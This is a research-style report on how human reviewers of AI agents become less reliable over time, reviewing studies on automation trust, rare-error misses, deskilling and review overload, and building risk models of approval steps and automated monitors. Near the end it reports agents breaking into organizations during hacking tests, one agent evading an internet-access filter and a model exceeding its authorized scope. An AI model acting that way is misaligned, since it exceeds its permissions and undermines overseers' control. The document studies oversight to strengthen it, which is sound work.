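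In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about 82 percent of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. The difference did not appear when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Trust and workload therefore interact, and a reviewer who approves an AI's actions between other tasks is worse placed to catch errors than one who only reviews. The effect developed within a single session, so trust does not always take months to weaken oversight.

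Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a comparable test with a coding agent. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, participants fixed 28, a miss probability of about 0.6.

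In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they did not recognize what it meant. Their confidence did not indicate whether they were right, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases they got wrong. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects they caught and 5.8 for those they missed.

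The result closest to a decay curve is how often participants fixed silent defects after the agent had visibly failed. When a silent defect came in the very next task, they fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. If this is right, a single success removes most of the caution that a failure creates, and someone reviewing an agent that is right 99 times in 100 is almost never in that cautious state. But the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and overall participants caught silent defects at about the same rate before a visible failure (39 percent) as after one (40 percent). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

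In this study, participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their first-round results, so fatigue was not the main influence. Practice probably helped, but several participants said that learning of a failure had made them check more carefully.

The kind of defect mattered more than anything the participants had just experienced. They fixed 8 percent of the silent defects in one task and 75 percent in another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the detectability of errors among the factors that effective error detection depends on, along with the overseer's ability and the available interventions. So an analyst who uses one q for a reviewer is averaging over both easy and nearly invisible errors. If the AI's mistakes become subtler, q rises even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

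### When unsafe proposals become rare

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when the rare thing looks the same each time. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by having participants search for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

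Professionals show the effect too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast screening clinic, where cancers are rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in one session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12 percent.

The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything become less willing to report a doubtful case and stop searching sooner. This overlaps with trust in the AI, but it can happen without automation. Rest doesn't help, because targets are just as rare on the next shift.

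Better AI systems make unsafe proposals rarer, so improving the agent could weaken the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer of agent actions had the miss rates from the tool search. If an agent makes 100 unsafe proposals in 1,000, the reviewer misses 16. If a better agent makes only 10, the reviewer misses 3. Unsafe proposals have fallen tenfold, but accidents have fallen only about fivefold. An event tree with the reviewer's miss rate q fixed at 0.16 would have predicted 1.6 accidents, about half as many, because it treats the frequency of the initiating event and the failure of the barrier as separate quantities.

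The rarity of bad actions may also explain part of the gap between the two permission experiments. Yan's participants saw 18 actions, seven of them overreaching, and approved 40 percent of those seven. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session, and 86 percent approved it. This comparison is weak evidence because the tasks, people and commands all differed.

### How users of coding agents change with experience

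The longest records of people supervising AI agents come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. New users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, according to *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted by The Greek Courier.

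The study describes the shift as a steady accumulation of trust, but it also suggests that some users may have been changing a setting to suit themselves once they knew the product, since Claude Code asked about each action by default. The people who reach 750 sessions are a selected group, because those who found the agent disappointing had probably stopped using it.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if that share of the prompts were safe. Users' settings are more informative, because they show that many users removed the approval step. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and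 that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In an event tree, a removed approval step is a missing barrier, which no value of q can describe.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and people may under-report this. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

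In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 percent) than among the others (67 percent). Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive. Neither survey followed people over time, and both rely on self-reports.

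Some approvals fail for reasons unrelated to fatigue or trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so being rested or suspicious doesn't help the reviewer see the danger.

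### The case that experienced users aim their attention better

The rise in interruptions allows a more favorable reading of Anthropic's data. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* presents experienced users as people who stop approving each step but step in more often when something looks unusual. That could be a better use of limited attention, and it roughly follows from Turan's model. It also fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 69 percent said they interrupt or redirect agents. Claude Code users who approve 97 percent of permission prompts reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they can still say no when a decision seems to deserve thought.

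Still, developers often interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, the most common reason, at 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. More interruptions could therefore improve the work without making it safer. When an agent runs on automatic approval, an interruption may also come too late to prevent a destructive action such as a deletion. The present evidence makes the favorable reading plausible for the quality of the work, but doesn't establish it for rare, irreversible actions.

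Programming expertise helped in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no difference, which counts against the idea that people learn to supervise AI by delegating to it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023, when they gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell at every level, to 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists, 25 percent for moderately experienced ones and 46 percent for very experienced ones.

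### Which effects have a measured curve

The best curve is for the low-prevalence effect, with miss rates measured at three levels of target rarity under controlled conditions, although the task was searching images, not judging an agent's commands. Mackworth's dial-watching experiment gives a curve for fatigue and recovery, also from a different task. For people approving agent actions, the only data are two points from Anthropic's testers, one early and one late in a session. These points come from different people and don't separate fatigue from trust. There are also two points for the loss of caution after a visible failure, one of them from six participants.

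No one has measured how a reviewer's reliability changes as trust in the AI builds over months. The February data follow trust across hundreds of sessions, but they record how often people approve and interrupt, and nobody placed known unsafe actions in those sessions to see how many got through. An analyst can therefore show that experienced users check less often, but would have to assume how fast their probability of missing an unsafe action rises.

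## Do skill loss and cost pressure weaken oversight over months and years?

Fatigue and trust in the AI can change a reviewer's reliability within a single session. Skill loss and cost pressure act over months and years, and they belong in different parts of a risk model. A reviewer who no longer does the work by hand may get worse at recognizing bad results, which would raise the miss probability q. An organization whose AI systems produce more than its staff can check may shorten checks or skip some, and unchecked work bypasses the barrier.

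Most research on skill loss measures how well people do a task without the AI, while oversight requires them to catch the AI's errors. The two abilities are related, since someone who can't write a correct database query will probably struggle to spot a wrong one. But a study of how well people work without the AI does not give a value for q.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do or judge a task because a machine now does it. The most direct evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

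Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The trial then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI according to their date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centers adopted it and the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou 2025), written for the American College of Gastroenterology, summarizes the results. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4 percent of 648 after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

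The detection rate covers all patients, including those with no adenoma, so subtracting it from one does not give the miss probability. Suppose the doctors had been finding adenomas in 70 percent of the patients who had them. A fall of about a fifth would lower that to 55 percent and raise the miss probability from 0.30 to 0.45.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. The later group of patients included more men, who were more likely to have an adenoma, so the difference in sex makes the drop harder to explain. Adjusted for age, sex and other factors, the odds of detection were still 31 percent lower after the change. Zhou is more concerned about differences that nobody recorded. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect detection. The decline may not have affected the most dangerous growths,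 since the number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same in both periods.

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raised another objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. In an aging model these explanations have different remedies, because rest relieves fatigue, instruction might correct a habit, and only practice rebuilds a lost skill.

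Some evidence favors a change of habit as the explanation. In letters about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes traveled a shorter distance over the image when the software was on, and infer that doctors wait for its marks instead of searching systematically. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation" for people turning their attention to the rest of a job when a tool reliably does part of it. They consider this harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should test whether the effect is real.

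A later Norwegian trial tested something similar and found no significant lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, with it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent of examinations in the three phases, and the seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a 24 percent fall in the odds of detection.

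The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for many of their examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the software is removed. People who oversee AI at work are like the Polish doctors because they keep using the AI while they check it, so a recovery that comes after its removal would not help them much.

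A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one center for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without the software. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study's authors included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues add that over three years doctors may get better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

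All three colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors found growths without AI. That is close to measuring oversight, because a doctor can catch a growth the software missed only by finding it unaided. But nobody counted the growths that the software missed and a doctor caught.

### Skills that people stop using

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports to estimate how quickly people lose skills that involve physical movement when they stop practicing entirely. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month. People had lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy and about 13 months when measured by speed. Occasional chances to perform the task may have changed the rate of decline.

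*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the earlier standard review, covered 53 articles and found that skills declined by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. Physical and speed-based tasks held up better than cognitive and accuracy-based ones. Reviewing an AI system's proposals is cognitive work that depends on accuracy, so this skill may decay faster than physical skills do. But reviewers still read code or contracts every day, so they never stop practicing entirely.

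Airline pilots are closer to reviewers, because they supervise an autopilot and seldom fly by hand. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The study tested hand flying rather than supervision. It also compared different pilots instead of following the same pilots over time, so it does not give a yearly rate of skill loss.

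In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Recognizing a failed instrument is an act of oversight, so this small study suggests that people may keep the ability to do a job by hand longer than the ability to notice that a machine is wrong. But Casner's team tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how fast either ability declines.

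### Skills that people never learn

Deskilling is the loss of a skill the reviewer once had. People who start a job with AI assistance may never acquire that skill, so an organization's ability to oversee AI could decline as experienced staff leave, even if no individual gets worse.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on how people learn with AI. The researchers asked 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

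The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's own summary. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to encountering errors and fixing them without help.

Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI group into six patterns of using the assistant, with average scores from 24 to 86 percent. People who asked conceptual questions or requested explanations scored far higher than those who had the assistant write or repair the code. The average for each pattern is uncertain because the group had only about 26 people, and more careful people may have chosen the higher-scoring patterns.

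The debugging questions come closer to measuring oversight than anything in the colonoscopy studies, because someone who reviews AI-written code needs to notice when it is wrong. But the participants answered them only once, in a quiz right after the task, where they expected errors. The experiment shows that people learned less with AI, but not whether the gap grows or closes over a year of work.

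In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, about 11 percent fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. Their performance with the AI also overstated how well they would do without it. The experiment measured how well people solved puzzles, not how well they oversaw an AI.

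*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examines the same problem in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Some users appeared to replace practice with AI and others to use it in addition to practice. Yao points out that the two groups can produce the same AI-assisted output despite having different skills, and the results suggest that tests that prohibit AI can tell them apart. These tests also measure how well people do a task themselves, rather than how well they oversee AI doing it.

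### When output outgrows review

Cost pressure can weaken oversight even if no reviewer loses skill. The effect is easiest to see in software companies because they record who reviewed each change. Programmers submit proposed changes, called pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before merging them into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests that month, 2.09 times the average for early 2025.

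Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment about twice as many as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent.

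The table applies these shares to a company that starts with 1,000 pull requests a month. It assumes that the starting shares describe early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | 990 |

Staff commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody looked at grew ninefold. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it did not reflect this increase. Rasmussen's account of drift toward accidents predicts this kind of blind spot.

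He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging. The loss of review therefore affected the company's work as a whole and did not come from special leniency toward AI.

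Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. The median gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. The number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell, which may mean that reviewers paid less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work by humans alone.

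The same pressure probably exists inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed and accepted it. That share has probably risen since. Both figures imply that programmers write less code themselves, though neither measures how carefully anyone read it. Overloaded reviewers may therefore also be losing their own skills, and an analyst who treats overload and skill loss as independent could underestimate their combined effect.

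### Why flat revert rates prove little

If weaker review had let more bad code through, one might expect the company to undo more changes. It did not. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and the share that were merged drifted down only from 91 to 85 percent. Whether this is reassuring depends on what makes a developer revert a change:

reverts = defects × share that review misses × share of those that someone later notices and reverts

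Invented numbers show how different kinds of review can produce the same revert rate.

| | Defects per 100 pull requests | Review catches | Defects that get through | Share later reverted | Reverts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound review | 5 | 60% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Weak review, better code | 2.5 | 20% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Weak review, fewer defects noticed | 5 | 20% | 4 | 25% | 1 |

In the third case, three defects per 100 pull requests remain in the product, compared with one in the first. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, more than nine times as many defects remain.

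The third case is plausible because people who have not read the code are less likely to notice what is wrong with it. Developers may also repair a defect with a new pull request instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, though they couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, which is evidence against this reading.

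Much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the data ended in April 2026, because the share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025. Its flaws may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues conclude that the evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out other harms. They measured how much checking people did, but nobody measured how many of the AI's errors the checkers caught.

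### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Competition can also lead a company to remove a barrier in a single decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An analyst could not have predicted this change from a failure rate that rises with age, and would have to enter it in the event tree on the day it happened.

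Later in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their oversight after their agents caused harm. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training its latest models for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the attack and published its findings.

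On September 20, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

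Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

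These steps are evidence against the idea that oversight only declines. Anthropic paused some of its work six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company's written commitments are a poor guide to what it will do, whether it makes them or drops them. But the pauses followed incidents, so they are more like repairs after a failure than scheduled maintenance. They also limit what the agents may do without giving individual reviewers more time or skill. Embedded evaluators could help with that by adding people whose job is oversight, but in early October 2026 they were a recent commitment with no published results.

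### Is there a yearly rate?

To estimate an equivalent of the aging acceleration a for human reviewers, researchers would have to measure the same reviewers' probability of missing an AI's errors at least twice, some months apart. None of these studies did so. The question is whether any of their results can substitute for that measurement.

The Polish result is a poor candidate for steady decline. If detection fell by a fifth every three months, it would be at about 40 percent of its starting level after a year, and the three-year study found no such decline. If the Polish effect is real, it is probably a single drop that occurs when people start using AI.

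The decay rate for unused skills at least comes from many studies, but it is in standard deviations and an event tree needs a probability. One way to convert it is to treat each judgment as a draw from a bell curve, with the reviewer catching the error if the draw falls above a fixed line. Losing 0.08 standard deviations a month moves the curve down. For a reviewer who starts with a miss probability of 0.10:

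| Months without practice | Skill lost (standard deviations) | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

This conversion relies on the untested assumption that a standard deviation in the skill studies corresponds to a standard deviation in a reviewer's judgments. It also describes someone who has stopped practicing completely. The Norwegian and three-year colonoscopy results are compatible with no loss. For skill, the evidence supports a range that starts at zero and has no firm upper limit. The figure of 0.37 after a year is a pessimistic case to try in a model, not an estimate.

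The evidence that human review covers a shrinking share of changes is better. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11 to 32 percent in at most 28 months, or by at least 9 percentage points a year. If reviewers consistently miss 10 percent of the defects in the changes they review, and unreviewed changes are just as risky as the others, the share of defects that no person catches rises from 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.20 to 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.10 = 0.39. The true increase in risk could be much smaller, because the company may have chosen its safest changes to go without human review and the automated reviewers may have caught some of the defects. The rate also comes from a single company that was trying to double its output, and other organizations would need to measure their own rates from their review logs.

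## How would the model be built for one approval step?

Nobody has measured how fast a reviewer's miss probability rises, but an analyst can still build the model with assumed numbers and see which of them matter. The simplest case is a single approval step.

### How existing AI risk models treat oversight

Several existing risk models for AI have room for such a step. The closest fit comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They write the expected loss from one decision as a product of three terms:

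expected loss = P(F) × P(H given F, A) × expected severity

P(F) is the probability that the AI system fails. The middle term is the probability that the failure leads to harm at automation level A, and the severity is the average loss when harm occurs. Srivastava and Sah show that, under their assumptions, the middle term equals the probability that the faulty output is acted on. If a person's approval is the only safeguard, this probability is the miss probability q.

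One of their examples is a lender whose AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month. Three percent of the decisions contain a failure, and each failure that goes through costs $50,000 on average. With almost no human review, 85 percent of failures go through, at a cost of $1,275,000 a month. With reviewers who catch 85 percent of failures, that cost falls to $225,000. The review costs $100,000, so the lender saves a net $950,000 a month.

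All these numbers are invented. The model also has no time variable, so it assumes that reviewers always catch 85 percent of failures. If q starts at 0.15 and rises by 0.10 a year, it reaches 0.45 after three years, and the monthly loss triples to $675,000. The review would still be worth paying for until q reached about 0.78, but the lender's forecast would underestimate the loss by $450,000 a month.

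The automation level A would not reveal this decline. Part of A is a score for who has the authority to decide, which is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves, and 1 if the system decides alone. Someone who approves every proposal after two seconds gets the same 0.5 as someone who reads every line. Srivastava and Sah suggest that organizations update their estimates as incident data accumulate. Those updates would eventually reflect the decline, but only after enough failures had passed approval.

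*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of harms. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and trace paths from each of these to harm. They rate the severity of each outcome on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale whose bands differ by orders of magnitude. They estimate likelihood over a time frame set at the start. They can use failure rates of human oversight as evidence for a step on a path.

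Under this framework, assessors repeat the assessment after a major model update, after someone discovers a new exploit, or on a schedule. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend indicators that track whether a safeguard is performing as expected, and they mention "control degradation" as a reason to revise a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. This approach is sensible for such a broad framework, but assessors can miss a slow decline if the likelihood bands are wide. If a band runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, an approval step whose yearly chance of a serious failure rises from 0.02 to 0.08 stays in the same band, so assessors could measure the reviewer correctly every year and still report the same likelihood.

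In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of triggering events, the probability that the whole sequence follows, and the harm. For cyberattacks they use four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, and a computer combines many random draws from these estimates into a distribution of total damage. The analyst also links the factors to indicators such as benchmark scores, so the estimate changes as AI systems become more capable.

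The four factors do not include the age of a safeguard. An analyst could represent a reviewer's decline by raising the chance of success at one stage, but would need a separate estimate of how much to raise it. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI as well as cyberattacks, so an approval step is within its scope. A formula for q over time could be used in any of these three models.

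### Matching the approval step to a nuclear category

Vrbanic and colleagues sorted worn components by whether their failure starts an accident, stays hidden until the plant needs them, or sets off an alarm. The approval step belongs with the hidden failures. A reviewer who no longer reads carefully still approves safe proposals as before, so the log looks normal until an unsafe proposal arrives. For hidden failures, Vrbanic and colleagues considered it crucial whether the plant needs the component before a test finds the problem.

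The event tree is short. The initiating event is an unsafe proposal from the agent. The first barrier is an automated monitor, a program that can block the proposal, and the second is the reviewer. If N unsafe proposals arrive each year, the monitor misses a share m of them, and the reviewer misses a share q of what is left, then

uncaught unsafe actions per year = N × m × q

This formula is correct only if the reviewer sees everything that the monitor lets through. In some systems, including the one Turan simulated, the monitor lets low-risk actions proceed and sends only the others to a person. An unsafe action then goes ahead if either barrier fails, and the formula becomes N × (m + (1 − m) × q). With two unsafe proposals a year and a miss probability of 0.10 for each barrier, the first arrangement gives 0.02 uncaught actions a year and the second gives 0.38. Because these results differ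 by a factor of 19, the analyst has to settle which arrangement applies before considering decline.

The next step is to replace the failure rate. A failure rate and an exposure time suit a standby pump, which either works or has failed. Reviewers are rarely so clear-cut, since a careless one still catches some unsafe proposals. The model therefore drops both quantities and describes the miss probability directly:

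q(t) = q₀ + a·(t − ρx)

Here q₀ is the miss probability at the start, t is the time since then in years, and x is the time of the last refresher training. The effective age from the nuclear model is t − ρx, where ρ is the share of accumulated decline that a refresher removes.

The aging acceleration a is the yearly increase in a failure rate for a pump but in a probability for a reviewer, so an analyst can't take its value from a nuclear database. Testing a pump ends hidden failures, but testing a reviewer only measures q unless it also lowers q by making the reviewer more careful or leading to a refresher.

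Some reviewers do switch suddenly from working to failed, for example by turning on automatic approval. The nuclear formula suits that case better. If a reviewer has a 20 percent chance per year of doing this, and a manager checks the settings every three months, the setting stays unnoticed for about a month and a half on average. The approval step is then missing about 2.5 percent of the time.

The straight line works only for small changes, because a probability cannot exceed 1. With q₀ = 0.10, a = 0.10 per year and no refreshers, the line reaches 1 after nine years and 1.1 after ten. A curve that levels off avoids this:

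q = 1 − (1 − q₀) × e^(−k × effective age)

Setting k to a/(1 − q₀), or 0.111, gives the curve the same initial slope as the line.

| Effective age (years) | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.70 |

The two are close enough for the first three years, so the worked example uses the line.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is an assumption. Two unsafe actions a year reach the approval step. The monitor misses 10 percent of them, and the reviewer sees all the ones it misses. The reviewer's miss probability starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.10 a year, and the reviewer takes refresher training every six months.

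Just before the refresher at year 3, the most recent one was at year 2.5. With ρ = 0.8, the effective age is 3 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 1 year, so q is 0.10 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.20. The rate of uncaught unsafe actions is 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years, compared with one every 50 years at the start.

| Refreshers | q just before the year 3 refresher | Uncaught actions a year at that point | Expected uncaught actions over all three years |
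|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| ρ = 0.95 | 0.1625 | 0.0325 | 0.08 |
| No decline at all | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The last column is lower than the yearly figures might suggest because the reviewer was more reliable in the first two years. With ρ = 0.8, the chance of at least one uncaught action in three years is about 9 percent, compared with about 6 percent with no decline. An organization would most likely see no accident either way, so it could learn little from a clean record about whether the reviewer had become less reliable.

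In this model, making refreshers more effective lowers q more than making them more frequent. Training the reviewer every three months instead of every six, with ρ still at 0.8, lowers q at year 3 from 0.20 to 0.18. Keeping the six-month schedule and raising ρ to 0.95 lowers it to 0.1625.

Over longer periods, the result depends on which of the two nuclear rules for overhauls the analyst applies to training. Under proportional age reduction, the rule in the equation above, q is 0.34 just before the refresher at year 10 if ρ = 0.8. Under proportional age setback, where each refresher also reverses part of the decline that earlier ones left, q never exceeds about 0.16. Setback may better describe habits that a refresher can correct at any time, while age reduction may better describe skills that the reviewer has not practiced for years. No study of AI reviewers has compared the two rules.

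### When the reviewer follows the monitor

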